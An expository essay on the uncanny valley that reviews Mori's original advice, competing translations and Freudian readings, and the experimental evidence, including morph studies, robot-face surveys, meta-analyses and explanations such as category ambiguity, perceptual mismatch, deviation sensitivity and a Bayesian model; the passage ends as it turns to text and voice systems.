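Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, where a moderate human likeness brings considerable affinity, rather than the second, because they risked falling into the valley on the way. He also predicted that a deliberately nonhuman design could reach a safe level of affinity. He observed that glasses look nothing like eyeballs, yet give the wearer a charming new pair of eyes. He preferred a wooden hand by a carver of Buddhist statues to the realistic prosthesis. The carved fingers bent at the joints, but the hand kept the colour of the wood and had no fingerprints.

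These are two different pieces of advice. A robot with a simple head and arms follows the first, while glasses, whose appeal does not depend on human likeness, follow the second. Mori's curve gives no reason to expect much affinity for a thing that looks as little like a person as glasses do, so the second piece of advice rests on his taste as a designer. He told an interviewer in 2012 that he had meant the valley more as advice to robot designers than as a scientific statement.

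MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, reads Mori more strictly, as saying that androids, the robots built to pass for human, can never become indistinguishable from real people. They therefore cannot reach the second peak, and only plainly robotic humanoids win affinity without risk. Borody (2013), in *The Japanese Roboticist Masahiro Mori's Buddhist Inspired Concept of "The Uncanny Valley"*, attributes a religious motive to Mori, a practising Buddhist who wrote *The Buddha in the Robot*. Borody takes him to be asking why anyone would create new beings that provoke aversion when they could create ones that invite compassion. Mori's essay mentions Buddhism only through the carver, so Borody's reading is a guess from Mori's other work.

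Robertson raises the harder objection that Mori considers the comfort of the person who shakes the artificial hand, whom Mori calls the average healthy person, and hardly considers what the wearer may want. Most makers of artificial limbs in Japan do the opposite of what Mori advised and copy real limbs closely, so that wearers can go about almost as if they had no disability. Even if every experiment had confirmed Mori's curve, a designer would still have to decide whose reaction counts.

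### Familiarity or affinity

The translation of *shinwakan*, Mori's name for the vertical axis, affects how researchers measure it. Many questionnaires used Reichardt's "familiarity", although familiarity cannot fall below zero as Mori's curve does. Diel and colleagues trace this problem to psychologists' habit of treating familiarity as the opposite of novelty, since nothing can be newer than completely new. The term also does not fit Mori's examples, such as the eerie hand, since everyone knows what a hand looks like. A follower of Freud would expect that hand to score high on familiarity, because for Freud the uncanny is something a person once knew well.

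"Affinity" avoids these problems, and Mori came to prefer it. Robertson, who worked from the Japanese, still translates the word as "familiar feeling", but she describes the reassuring ease people have with what they know, which is close to affinity. The disagreement is mostly over whether "familiar" is meant in its everyday or its technical sense.

The choice of word still affected the experiments. According to *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, a paper on repeated meetings with a robot, researchers have measured *shinwakan* as familiarity, likeability, affinity and eeriness. A mechanical robot of a new design can look unfamiliar without being eerie, and an android can be eerie without looking unfamiliar. Diel and colleagues found no significant valley in the pooled studies that measured familiarity, but found one for interpersonal warmth and for ratings of the eerie feeling itself. Warmth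 is an imperfect substitute too because, as they remark, someone may feel warmly towards the conductor in *The Polar Express* and still find his computer-animated face uncanny.

### Where Mori and Freud part company

Mori attributes the uncanny feeling to an object that looks or feels almost human, and in his handshake example the feeling arrives when the person realizes the hand is artificial. Freud attributes it to something that revives an old belief or a repressed wish. Both use hands as examples, severed ones in Freud and artificial ones in Mori. But Mori's graph cannot include Freud's examples of accidentally returning to the same street or encountering the number 62 all day, because they involve no object whose human likeness anyone could rate.

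Freud's explanation depends mainly on belief, since a talking doll is uncanny only to someone in whom it revives a surmounted belief. Mori's requires much less. In his handshake example, a person briefly believes that an artificial hand is real and then learns otherwise, which is a mistake about one hand rather than about what can happen in the world. If the monkeys that looked least at a realistic artificial monkey face felt anything like human eeriness, Freud's explanation would have trouble accounting for them, since monkeys presumably have no surmounted belief in spirits. Mori, however, writes as if all healthy people would react alike, while Robertson thinks it more likely that age, religion, culture and many other factors influence the response.

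Freud and Mori both thought the setting could remove the uncanny feeling. Freud's example was the fairy tale, whose talking spoons don't trouble readers. Mori's was the puppet theatre, which works partly in the same way because the audience becomes absorbed, but he also stresses that distance hides the puppet's size and skin. In effect, this distance moves the puppet to the right on his graph, toward greater human likeness. He thought darkness made the feeling worse.

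Freud and Mori also disagree about who can prevent the uncanny feeling. Freud thinks the person who feels it can escape by completely shedding the old beliefs, though few people manage this. Mori offers that person no way out and leaves the task to the designer.

Neither allowed much for habit, which Jentsch had stressed, and Mori's graph has no axis for time. Robertson cites a finding that observers need about two seconds to notice that a slightly moving android is not a person, and argues that the eerie moment may last little longer. Borody reports that David Hanson, whose company makes lifelike robot heads, has said people get used to them within minutes. But Hanson has a commercial interest in that claim, and the two-second finding measures how long people take to recognise an android, not how quickly the eerie feeling fades.

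### The first morphs

Hardly anyone tested the curve for thirty-five years. In 2006 MacDorman and Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist who builds androids modelled on living people, morphed a picture of a mechanical-looking robot into one of an android and then a human, in 12 levels. Participants rated each picture from mechanical to humanlike, and for eeriness and familiarity. Human likeness rose steadily along the series, but eeriness was highest and familiarity lowest about halfway.

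This looked like Mori's valley, but Lischetzke, Izydorczyk and colleagues note in *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley and Individuals' Need for Structure* that MacDorman and Ishiguro ran no statistical test of the curve's shape. Burleigh, Schoenherr and Lacroix (2013) raised a more damaging objection to the pictures themselves in *Does the uncanny valley exist?* The robot in one series had a large black dot on its forehead, and the morphing software carried the dot into more human-looking pictures, where it could pass for a bullet hole, a tumour or a third eye. Parts of the robot's metal chassis also survived. Participants found the pictures with the dot eeriest, so they may have been reacting to what looked like a hole in the face.

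Researchers then tried to vary human likeness without such accidents. In 2009 MacDorman and others changed the texture and geometric detail of a single digital face and found that eeriness varied linearly with human likeness, with no valley. Burleigh and colleagues ran a similar test with four digital faces and 164 students. They varied each face's proportions and its number of polygons, the small flat surfaces that make up a digital model, and again found a linear relation. In a second experiment they found a curved relation only when they blended a human with something nonhuman, and they concluded that mixing categories might have produced the earlier valleys.

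These results may not be strong evidence against Mori, because digital faces may cover only the right-hand end of his graph. If every face in an experiment is already more humanlike than the one at the lowest point of the valley, the researchers will see only the climb out of it. In *Uncanny but not confusing*, Mathur, Reichling and colleagues make this criticism of several studies that found no valley, some of which used as few as three pictures. Diel and colleagues found a pattern in the morph studies that is consistent with this explanation. Studies that found no valley had blended a person with a matching avatar whose face had the same shape, while those that found one had started from a robot, an animal or a cartoon.

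Diel and colleagues themselves offer another explanation for the pattern, which would weaken the case for Mori's curve. Designers make robots and dolls to be attractive, and human faces evolved alongside human taste in faces. A picture halfway between them was neither designed nor evolved, so the wider the gap between the two originals, the odder the middle is likely to be. Lischetzke and colleagues found the valley in two morph experiments, with 226 and 336 participants, using models that account for differences between people, but better statistics do not remove this doubt. In the second experiment, the valley was deeper for people who dislike disorder and unpredictability.

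*A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) judged the evidence for the hypothesis inconsistent. An earlier study, *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, returned to Mori's own example and showed people pictures of hands. Across all the pictures, the moderately humanlike hands were the eeriest, but within each type of hand, the more humanlike pictures were less eerie. *Circling Around the Uncanny Valley* (Lay, Brace and colleagues, 2016) warned of circular reasoning in research on near-human figures. Researchers who choose near-human figures because they look creepy will inevitably find that near-human figures are creepy.

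### Real robots and real money

Maya Mathur and David Reichling addressed both problems in their study of 80 robot faces by using real robots and choosing the pictures by fixed rules. For instance, the robots had to be capable of physical movement and could not have been marketed as toys, because toys are often meant to look adorable (Slate, 2015). Participants rated how mechanical or human each face looked and estimated how friendly or creepy it would be to deal with the robot in an everyday situation, such as asking a question at a museum's information desk.

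As human likeness increased, likability rose, fell sharply, and rose again. The controlled series of edited faces also produced a valley. Speaking to Discover, Mathur described the reaction as "a complex feeling of revulsion and creepiness".

In the investment game, participants had up to $100 and decided how much to give each robot in the hope of a return. The sums also followed a valley, and they depended on subtle cues in the robots' expressions that people use to judge one another. If the finding holds, people not only like near-human faces less but also risk less money on them. But Mathur and Reichling themselves asked whether the players really credited the robots with intentions or only acted as if they did. When Diel and colleagues included the game in their own analysis, the sums showed no significant effect. The result comes from a single paper and is much less secure than the valley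 in likability.

Mathur and Reichling also had few faces at the very human end. In the follow-up, Mathur and colleagues used 182 faces, 122 of robots and 60 of people, all shown from the front with neutral expressions. The human-likeness scale ran from −100 (extremely mechanical) to +100 (extremely humanlike), and the researchers spread the faces so that every 50-point stretch held at least 20. The 358 participants, mostly students, came from six colleges and universities in the United States, Hungary, the Netherlands and Italy. They rated every face for human likeness and likability in separate sessions about a week apart, so that one rating would not influence the other. The researchers had preregistered their methods.

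They fitted polynomial curves to the average ratings and used a standard criterion that rewards close fit and penalises extra terms. Mori's shape needs only a cubic, which can turn twice. The best fit was a sixth-degree curve, and these were its main points:

| Point on the curve | Human likeness (−100 to +100) | Likability (−100 to +100) |
|---|---|---|
| First peak | −80.9 | −18.0 |
| Bottom of the valley | −23.6 | −67.4 |
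| Second peak | 93.2 | 59.6 |

There is a valley, and Mathur and colleagues found it again at six sites. Mori drew its lowest point just short of the human end, but they found it at about 38 per cent on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent human, among faces that people still saw as more mechanical than human. Category confusion did not account for the valley.

The first peak is even further from Mori's drawing, because people still disliked the robots there, only less than those on either side. Mathur and colleagues conclude that designers who follow Mori and make robots plainly mechanical might severely limit their social success. That goes a little too far. The likability scale ran from unfriendly, unpleasant and creepy to friendly and pleasant, so a robot could score −18 by looking cold or dull without being creepy at all. The faces also had neutral expressions for experimental control, which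 a designer of a friendly robot would not choose. A fitted polynomial is also least reliable near the ends of its range, where the first peak lies.

### What happens when the studies are pooled

Diel and colleagues searched for every study that had tested the valley for statistical significance and could use 72 of them, from 56 papers. They converted each result into Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two average ratings in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

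g = (m₁ − m₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two averages, s is their typical standard deviation, and df, the degrees of freedom, grows with the sample size. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Across 247 results the average effect size was 1.01, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.80 to 1.22. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means the average rating for a near-human figure is worse than about 84 per cent of the ratings for the figures beside it on the graph.

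The real effect is probably smaller. Small studies reported much larger effects than big ones, which often happens when journals prefer striking results. After Diel and colleagues dropped the 66 least precise results, the average fell to 0.68. They had also left out 26 studies that reported too little data to calculate an effect, mainly for nonsignificant results. The significant results have mostly very low p-values, as expected if a true effect exists, but this check doesn't account for the nonsignificant results missing from the average.

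How researchers made their pictures mattered a good deal:

| What the participants judged | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, by any technique | 1.94 | 1.28 to 2.60 |
| Distorted faces | 1.46 | 0.69 to 2.24 |
| Existing robots, characters and people | 1.20 | 1.02 to 1.38 |
| The same kind of figures, but only in standardised pictures | 0.82 | −0.12 to 1.77 |
| Figures drawn with more or less realism | 0.99 | 0.62 to 1.36 |
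| Morphs | 0.94 | 0.64 to 1.24 |

Diel and colleagues also found significant effects for distorted voices and unnatural motion. They found none for faces with swapped features, for voices that did not match the face, for altered emotional expressions, or for live encounters with robots, although only one paper had tested live encounters. The interval for standardised pictures includes zero, but it is based on only three studies. The result for animals supports Mori's curve but complicates his explanation of it. If an almost-real cat also provokes the reaction, his horizontal axis cannot measure human likeness alone.

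Among the questionnaires, those using words such as "threatening", "likable", "ugly" and "eerie" found the largest effects, while measures of general anxiety found none. Among the indirect measures, people chose near-human figures less often, looked at them for less time and took longer to say what they were. How often people cut an encounter short showed no significant effect, and in some of those studies "boring" explained their leaving better than "unnerving" did. Diel and colleagues recommend negative words such as "eerie", because positive ones confound the valley with people's general preference for human beings.

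That preference creates a problem for the headline figure. The effect was 1.34 on the human side of the valley, where near-human figures give way to real people, and 0.64 on the nonhuman side, where affinity is supposed to fall as machines become more humanlike. Anyone who likes people better than androids will produce a gap on the human side, even if affinity never dips. Only the nonhuman side tests the claim that made Mori famous, and the effect there is about half as large.

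Mara, Appel and Gnambs, in *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, pooled the research differently and did not find the drop. They included only studies that showed people real robots, live or in pictures and videos, and used the Godspeed scales, a standard questionnaire that scores human likeness and likability, usually from 1 to 5. They had 131 ratings from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. Likability rose with human likeness, then levelled off about three quarters of the way along the scale. They could not say what happens beyond that point, because hardly any robot had scored above 3.5 for human likeness. A third of the ratings were of one small humanoid, NAO.

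Mara and colleagues treat the question of the valley as open for lack of very humanlike robots. That is a fair reason to keep an open mind about the valley Mori drew, but it does not apply to the one Mathur and colleagues found, which was deepest 38 per cent of the way along the scale of human likeness. On a scale from 1 to 5, that point is about 2.5, and the median robot in Mara and colleagues' collection scored 2.61. If the two scales meant the same thing, Mara and colleagues' curve should dip near the middle of their collection, but it is still rising there.

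The most likely explanation is that the two groups of people encountered the robots differently. Most samples in the Godspeed studies rated a single robot, which often moved or talked to them and came from a laboratory that presumably wanted people to like it. Mathur and colleagues' participants rated 182 photographs in a row, including real human faces for comparison. A face that seems passable alone may look bad after a few attractive ones. The studies also used different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the valley depends partly on what else people see.

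Mara and colleagues also tested Mori's claim about movement. People saw moving robots as more humanlike than still ones but did not like them any more or less, and movement did not change the shape of the curve. Only 19 of the 131 ratings were of still robots, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect, but the steep second curve in Mori's essay has little support.

### The shape that the data support

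The best-supported part of the curve is the long climb at the right. Real human faces are the most likable, and near-human robots fall well short of them. The next best-supported part is a dip in likability among partly humanlike robot faces, which appears when people compare many still pictures. Recent studies have found similar patterns. In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, people rated androids as less likable, friendly and relaxing than both robots and humans, and the androids' ratings were closer to the robots' than to the humans'. Yamaguchi, Bautista and Daly, in *Electrophysiological Correlates of the Uncanny Valley*, found that likability and the N400, a brain response about 0.4 seconds after a person sees something, had the same curved relationship with human likeness.

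The data do not support a high first peak followed by a plunge just before the fully human end. Little evidence suggests that movement deepens the valley, and nobody has convincingly shown that the valley appears when people meet one robot in person. In a 2009 test with android and human partners, people liked the android no less than the human, so the researchers argued that Mori's idea should no longer hold android builders back.

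A single scale of human likeness may also be the wrong thing to plot. In a doctoral dissertation, Ratajczyk found that sentiment worsened steadily as general human likeness increased, and that only particular features, especially facial ones, had a curved relation to eeriness. In a student thesis on chatbot profile pictures, Reitter tested for the cubic curve and did not find it.

Even where a valley exists, it predicts little about how people will rate a given machine. Researchers use adjusted R-squared to report how well a curve fits. It is the share of the variation in ratings that the curve explains, less a penalty for each extra term. A value of about 0.29 is respectable in this kind of psychology, but it means the curve explains only about 29 per cent of the differences in ratings between robots. Expression, styling, attractiveness and chance account for the rest.

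Explaining 29 per cent of the variance reduces the typical prediction error by only about 16 per cent, because the error shrinks with the square root of the unexplained share, and the square root of 0.71 is 0.84. Suppose that robots' average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100 typically lie 30 points from the overall mean. Predicting the mean for every robot would then typically be wrong by about 30 points, and using the curve would reduce that to about 25. A prediction from the curve would need a margin of roughly 50 points either way to be right 19 times in 20. In Mathur and colleagues' data, the drop from the first peak to the bottom of the valley was 49 points, so a robot that the curve puts at the bottom could turn out as well liked as one on the peak. In Mara and colleagues' collection, the curve explained only about 5 per cent of the variance between samples and would hardly improve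 on predicting the mean.

These figures also concern averages over many people. When Mathur and colleagues analysed individual ratings instead of averages for each face, the curve became much weaker, which they attributed to noise in how each person judged human likeness. Whatever the reason, one user's reaction to a robot is harder to predict than the average reaction. A company choosing between a hundred designs could use the curve to decide which ones to worry about first. For a single face, such as Emma's, the company would learn more by showing it to a few dozen people than by consulting the curve.

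## Eeriness from features that do not fit together

Mori's curve, where it holds up, shows roughly how humanlike the disliked machines are, but not why people dislike them. Psychologists have proposed three explanations that rest on perception and need no theory about what people believe. They differ on why a robot with lifelike skin and glass eyes that move slightly too slowly would make people uneasy. Under category ambiguity, people feel uneasy because they cannot decide whether they are looking at a person or a machine. Under perceptual mismatch, they may know it is a machine, but the combination of human skin and mechanical eyes bothers them. Under deviation sensitivity, the skin hardly matters. People have watched eyes all their lives, so they notice at once when eyes move wrongly, and they dislike it.

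This robot fits all three explanations, as do most robots that people call uncanny. To test the explanations separately, researchers have had to find or build things that fit only one.

### Category ambiguity

Category ambiguity is the modern version of Jentsch's doubt. On this account, viewers sort a thing as "human" or "not human" by a single quantity, how human it looks overall. The boundary between the categories is the point at which half of all viewers would say "human". Unease should be strongest at that boundary and fade on either side. The difficulty of deciding should also cause the unease, so a face that is hard to sort should be less likable than an equally humanlike face that is easy to sort. The explanation fails if the most disliked faces are easy to sort, or if people do not mind the ones that are hardest to sort.

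Mathur and colleagues tested both predictions in the same study that produced their curve. In a separate session, participants saw each face and clicked "robot" or "human" as fast as they could while software recorded the path of the mouse. People torn between two answers tend to drift towards one button before settling on the other, so the researchers measured how often the mouse reversed direction, how far it strayed from a straight line to the chosen button, and the area between that line and the actual path.

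Nearly everyone classified the most disliked faces, at −23.6 for human likeness, as robots. Participants were evenly split between robot and human at 42.5, about 71 per cent of the way to fully human, and on average they did not dislike the faces there. None of the three mouse measures of confusion peaked near the valley. Reversals were most frequent at 34.3, and the other two measures were highest at 95.3, among faces that were nearly or actually human.

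Mathur and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. For a set increase in human likeness, likability rose by 30 to 33 points directly, and by between −0.6 and 2.8 points by way of confusion. These figures are not decisive, because the share of the effect that passed through the combined measure of confusion could plausibly lie anywhere from −19 to 65 per cent. The increase also started from the average face, at −12.3, already past the bottom of the valley, so the analysis covers part of the rise out of the valley and none of the fall into it. The distance between the two locations is much better evidence, because confusion that is slight at −23.6 can hardly be the reason why people like those faces least.

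Some earlier experiments did find the strongest dislike where sorting was slowest. Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Deviation from typical organic voices best explains a vocal uncanny valley*, suggest this is because many of those experiments used morphs. The middle picture of a morph is both the hardest to sort and the least like anything that exists, so the two properties vary together.

Diel and Lewis used voices to test whether things seem uncanny because they are hard to categorize. Fifty psychology students rated how uncanny and how humanlike a set of voices sounded, and sorted each one as humanlike or not. The set included 15 recordings of people with severe voice disorders, such as paralysed vocal folds. Listeners found these voices far more uncanny than ordinary or synthetic ones, but no harder to sort. Across all the voices, neither the time people took to sort a voice nor how much they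 disagreed about sorting it predicted how uncanny it sounded.

The version of Jentsch's idea that psychologists can measure has done badly in experiments. Jentsch could still object that a quick click on one of two buttons does not capture the half-conscious doubt he had in mind. He was also more concerned with whether a thing is alive than with whether it is a robot.

### Perceptual mismatch

The mismatch explanation predicts that a face becomes eerier as its features differ more in how human they look. For example, two faces might both score 50 out of 100 for overall human likeness. Every feature of the first looks about half human, while the second has fully human skin and mouth but fully mechanical eyes and jaw. Only the second should be eerie. The explanation would be wrong if people found both faces equally eerie, or if increasing the differences between features had no effect on eeriness.

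Kätsyri and colleagues reviewed the experiments up to 2015 and concluded that the evidence supported mismatch but did not support the idea that ambiguity makes people dislike something. They counted as mismatch both features with different levels of realism, such as artificial eyes on a humanlike face, and unusual features, such as very large eyes on an otherwise human face. Deviation sensitivity explains the effect of large eyes at least as well, because the eyes may be realistic and still the wrong size.

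*Understanding the Uncanny* (Strait, Floerke and colleagues, 2017) most directly tests mismatch against ambiguity. In the experiment, 72 people viewed 60 photographs, ten from each of six groups, for up to 12 seconds each, and could press the space bar to remove a picture. The groups included "mismatched" robots, which had a humanlike head on a mechanical body, like Albert Hubo, a walking robot with Einstein's face, and "lifelike" robots, which were androids easily mistaken for humans. They also included people with bionic limbs and people wearing black contact lenses that covered the whole visible eye. After each picture, participants classified it as a robot or a person and rated how atypical and how eerie it was.

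| Group | Atypicality | Sorted wrongly | Eeriness | Picture ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robots | 2.37 | 0% | 2.50 | 30% |
| Mismatched robots | 6.30 | 3% | 6.09 | 46% |
| Lifelike robots | 5.01 | 26% | 3.57 | 32% |
| Ordinary people | 1.22 | 0% | 1.26 | 37% |
| People with bionic limbs | 2.20 | 1% | 4.50 | 27% |
| People with black lenses | 6.49 | 14% | 6.05 | 48% |

Among the robots, mismatched features explain eeriness much better than confusion over whether a robot is human. Participants mistook the lifelike androids for people about a quarter of the time, yet rated them only a little eerier than ordinary robots and did not dismiss them much more often. They found the robots with humanlike heads on mechanical bodies the eeriest, though they almost never mistook them for people.

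Among the people the order was reversed, and the group that Strait and colleagues had chosen as ambiguous, the wearers of black lenses, was the eeriest. They read this as tentative support for category ambiguity, but rightly warned that their own check on the pictures had gone wrong. Participants rated the lens wearers as the most atypical group in the whole set, so the lenses made people look strange much more than they made them hard to classify. Using the atypicality ratings instead of the labels removes the contradiction, because more atypical groups were eerier among both robots and people.

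The results for people with bionic limbs are a reason not to rely too heavily on eeriness ratings. Participants rated these people fairly high on eeriness, at 4.50, but dismissed their pictures less often than those of ordinary people, and seldom because they felt unnerved. Most of those who kept looking said they were interested. Some participants may have used "eerie" to mean unusual, because a rating scale offers few ways to record that.

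Strait and colleagues also tested whether people who already disliked robots found them eerier. None of the 48 correlations was significant. With only 72 participants, the researchers could have missed a weak link, but the result fits the idea that the reaction begins in perception and depends little on people's opinions of robots.

Mismatch can also occur between senses. In 2011 Mitchell and colleagues paired a robot and a human being each with a synthetic voice and a human one, and found both mismatched pairings eerier than the matched ones. A humanlike voice can therefore make a plain robot eerier. But the pooled studies showed no significant effect for mismatched voices. Higgins, Zibrek and colleagues (2022), writing about voices for realistic virtual characters, also point out that altering a recording to make it sound artificial can introduce flaws, and listeners may react to those.

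Whether mismatched features cause eeriness seems to depend on what kind of thing has them. In *Familiar faces rendered strange*, Chattopadhyay and MacDorman had 365 participants sort and rate objects, animals and people as some of their features became less realistic than others. Inconsistent realism made the animals and people look unfamiliar and eerie, but not the objects. The researchers attributed this to perceptual narrowing, the process in early life by which perception becomes tuned to the kinds of things a person sees most.

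### What the brain does with an android

The best-known evidence for mismatch comes from a brain-imaging study, *The thing that should not be*. Saygin, Chaminade and colleagues filmed Repliee Q2, an android modelled on a living woman, as it waved, drank from a cup and wiped a table. They then removed as much of its skin and hair as they could, covered the rest, and filmed it making the same programmed movements. Finally, they filmed the woman doing the same things. The android looked human but moved like a machine, while the appearance and movement of the stripped robot and the woman matched.

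Twenty people watched two-second clips in the scanner, and 19 gave usable data. The researchers relied on repetition suppression, the tendency of brain regions to respond less to something they have just processed. The size of the drop shows which regions are sensitive to what was repeated. The drop was similar for the woman and the bare robot but larger for the android, especially in a part of the parietal lobe that helps people recognise actions. Saygin and colleagues suggest that the brain predicts human movement from a human appearance and has to deal with an error when the movement is mechanical.

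Mechanical movement alone cannot explain the difference, because the bare robot moved identically. Human appearance alone cannot explain it either, because the woman looked human too. Category ambiguity is also an unlikely cause, because the participants had seen every clip beforehand and the researchers had told them which figures were robots.

But the experiment was about prediction, and its link to eeriness is an inference. In the scanner, people answered true-or-false questions about the actions, not about how they felt. Saygin and colleagues point out that a prediction error in this technical sense is different from conscious surprise. The experiment also didn't include the opposite mismatch, a machine-like figure that moves like a human.

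Two later studies recorded electrical activity from the scalp, which shows timing more precisely. *Uncanny valley as a window into predictive processing in the social brain* compared still pictures and videos of a human, a mechanical robot and a realistic robot. The N400 response, which tends to be larger when something is unexpected, differed between the stills and the videos, and the researchers attributed this to a mismatch between human appearance and mechanical motion. *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* used only stills, which ruled out any mismatch with motion. The average brain waves for androids and real people showed no convincing difference. A pattern-recognition program could tell the two apart with at most 62 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. It could do so about a tenth of a second after a picture appeared, probably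 because of simple visual differences between the pictures, and again between 0.5 and 0.7 seconds. The researchers speculate that the later signal reflects unease, but it could equally reflect a judgement that the face is not real, which a person can make without feeling uneasy.

### Deviation sensitivity

Deviation sensitivity needs neither two categories nor two clashing features. It takes in how far a thing departs from what is normal for its kind, and how expert the viewer is in that kind. The greater the expertise, the more a given departure should disturb. Diel (2023), in *At the fringes of normality*, built a general theory on this idea. In simplified form:

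eeriness = baseline + (expertise in the kind) × (distance from normal)

For any one kind of thing, eeriness rises in a straight line with deviation from what is typical. The valley appears only when a researcher plots several kinds together. A toy robot may differ greatly from other toy robots, but few people are experts on toy robots, so its line is nearly flat. An android differs only slightly from a person, but viewers judge it by the standards for people, for which the line is steep. A real person hardly deviates. Arranged by human likeness, the three give low, high and low eeriness.

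The theory would be wrong if the same fault were equally disturbing in familiar and unfamiliar things, or if learning about a kind of thing made its odd members less disturbing. Jentsch thought that experience calms people, but his nurses were used to disturbing sights, while Diel's experts are used to what is normal. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* tested the second kind of experience by training participants to recognise Greebles, invented figures that psychologists use because nobody has grown up with them. Expertise made misshapen Greebles more uncanny. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between faces and other objects, because faces differ from objects in many ways besides familiarity.

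Diel and Lewis made the comparison with sound, distorting the pitch of human speech and of cats' meows by the same procedure. Distortion raised uncanniness by 3.43 standard deviations for the human voices and by 2.16 for the meows, as the theory predicts. But listeners already found ordinary meows more uncanny than ordinary speech, and after distortion the two were about equal. The increase may have been larger for human voices simply because they started lower.

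Diel's most surprising extension is to things that do not look human. In experiments on written text, he varied the legibility and appearance of sentences and the ambiguity of their words and meanings. He concluded that disturbing the arrangement of the letters made text uncanny, and that difficulty in processing it did not. In three further experiments, he found an uncanny valley for physical places, which he attributed to deviations in their structure. A corridor with a door in its ceiling would be an example. If people can find a page or a corridor uncanny, then human likeness matters mainly because people are most familiar with other humans.

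Diel and Lewis measured uncanniness by averaging two scales, one from "not eerie" to "eerie" and the other from "not strange" to "strange". This inflates their results, because a distorted voice is strange almost by definition, so part of the link they found between deviation and uncanniness comes from the measure itself. The two ratings were fairly closely correlated, and other researchers have found the same effect when measuring eeriness alone, so the problem weakens the case for deviation sensitivity but does not refute it.

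### A formula for surprise

Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, put ambiguity and mismatch into a single equation. They assume that a person who sees a machine works out how well each category explains it. Surprise is the negative logarithm of that fit, so it is high when a category explains the thing badly. Affinity is the negative of surprise, averaged over the two categories according to how probable each one is:

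A(y) = p(R | y) × ln p(y | R) + p(H | y) × ln p(y | H)

The symbols have these meanings:

- y is the human likeness that the person observes, and A(y) is the resulting affinity.
- R is the robot category and H the human category. Below, c stands for either.
- p(y | c) is how likely a member of category c is to look like y. It follows a normal curve, centred on the category's mean μ_c.
- s_c, the spread of that curve, equals √(σ_c² + σ_l²). Here σ_c² is how widely the person expects members of the category to vary, and σ_l² is how imprecisely the person sees the thing.
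- p(c | y) is the probability that the thing belongs to category c, given how it looks.

Written out, the two ingredients are:

p(y | c) = 1 / (s_c √(2π)) × exp(−(y − μ_c)² / (2 s_c²))

p(c | y) = π_c p(y | c) / (π_R p(y | R) + π_H p(y | H))

where π_c is how probable the category was before the person looked.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Let human likeness run from 0 to 1, with the typical robot at 0, the typical human at 1, and both categories equally probable beforehand. Suppose first that both spreads are 0.2. At y = 0.5, the two categories fit the thing equally badly. Each gives a value of 1.995 × exp(−3.125), or about 0.088, whose logarithm is −2.43. Each category also has a probability of one half, so affinity is −2.43, the lowest point between the two means.

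Now suppose that people expect robots to vary more than humans do, with spreads of 0.25 and 0.1. The lowest point moves to about 0.68 and gets deeper:

| Human likeness y | Affinity, spreads 0.2 and 0.2 | Affinity, spreads 0.25 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | −2.43 | −1.53 |
| 0.68 | −0.64 | −3.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.38 |

The second column of affinities looks more like Mori's drawing, with a dip on the human side of the midpoint and a higher peak after it. The formula has no separate symbol for deviation sensitivity, but a narrow human category has the same effect. With the unequal spreads, moving from 0.98 to 0.78 lowers affinity by about 2.5 units, while moving from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers it by about 0.6.

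For mismatch, Honda and colleagues give the observer two observations, appearance y_a and motion y_m. The affinity under each category then loses an extra amount:

σ_c² (y_a − y_m)² / (2D_c), where D_c = σ_a²σ_m² + σ_a²σ_c² + σ_m²σ_c²

Here σ_a² and σ_m² measure how imprecisely the person sees appearance and motion. The loss is zero when appearance and motion agree, grows with the square of the gap between them, and is larger for a given gap when the person sees both clearly.

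Honda and colleagues then tested the single-feature version on 33 adults, using morphs between robot and human faces. Participants looked at a robot picture for seven seconds, then at a morph, and rated how familiar the morph felt. Honda and colleagues expected blurring the morph to make observation less precise, and so make the dip shallower. Blurred morphs did score higher in the robot-side and middle part of the series, with no significant difference at its ends. Blurring the robot picture was expected to loosen people's idea of what a robot looks like, lowering ratings for robot-like faces and raising them for faces in the middle. Ratings for the middle faces did not rise. The predicted drop for robot-like faces has less support than Honda and colleagues claim, because a sharp robot picture raised ratings slightly across the whole series, with no sign of a larger effect on robot-like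 faces.

The successful prediction has a rival explanation too. Blur hides the flaws that morphing leaves in a picture, and participants may have preferred not to see them. The rating scale also measured familiarity, which is a weak measure of the uncanny valley.

The multi-site study raises a deeper problem for the formula. Between the two means, affinity falls as long as the robot category clearly explains the thing better, and it can rise only once the human category becomes a plausible alternative. The dip must therefore lie near the category boundary. With the unequal spreads in the example, the boundary is at 0.69, just beyond the dip. Mathur and colleagues found a boundary at 0.71 on the same scale, but the faces that people liked least were at 0.38. The single-feature formula cannot put a valley at 0.38 without moving the boundary. The two-feature version could, if robots around 0.38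 combined human and mechanical parts, as Albert Hubo does. Mathur and colleagues have published their pictures and suggest using them to check this.

The formula also treats everything unexpected as unpleasant and everything typical as appealing. In the example with equal spreads, a perfectly typical robot is as likable as a perfectly typical person, which no study of real faces has found. The formula works better as an account of the dip than of liking.

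### When the system is only text or a voice

None of the experiments on faces applies directly to a system without one, but each explanation still makes a prediction about it.

If category ambiguity causes unease, it should do so only while people are unsure whether a person or a machine is writing or speaking, as they might be with a stranger on the phone. A chatbot that everyone knows to be a chatbot should not cause it. The evidence on faces suggests that even uncertainty about a caller would cause little unease.

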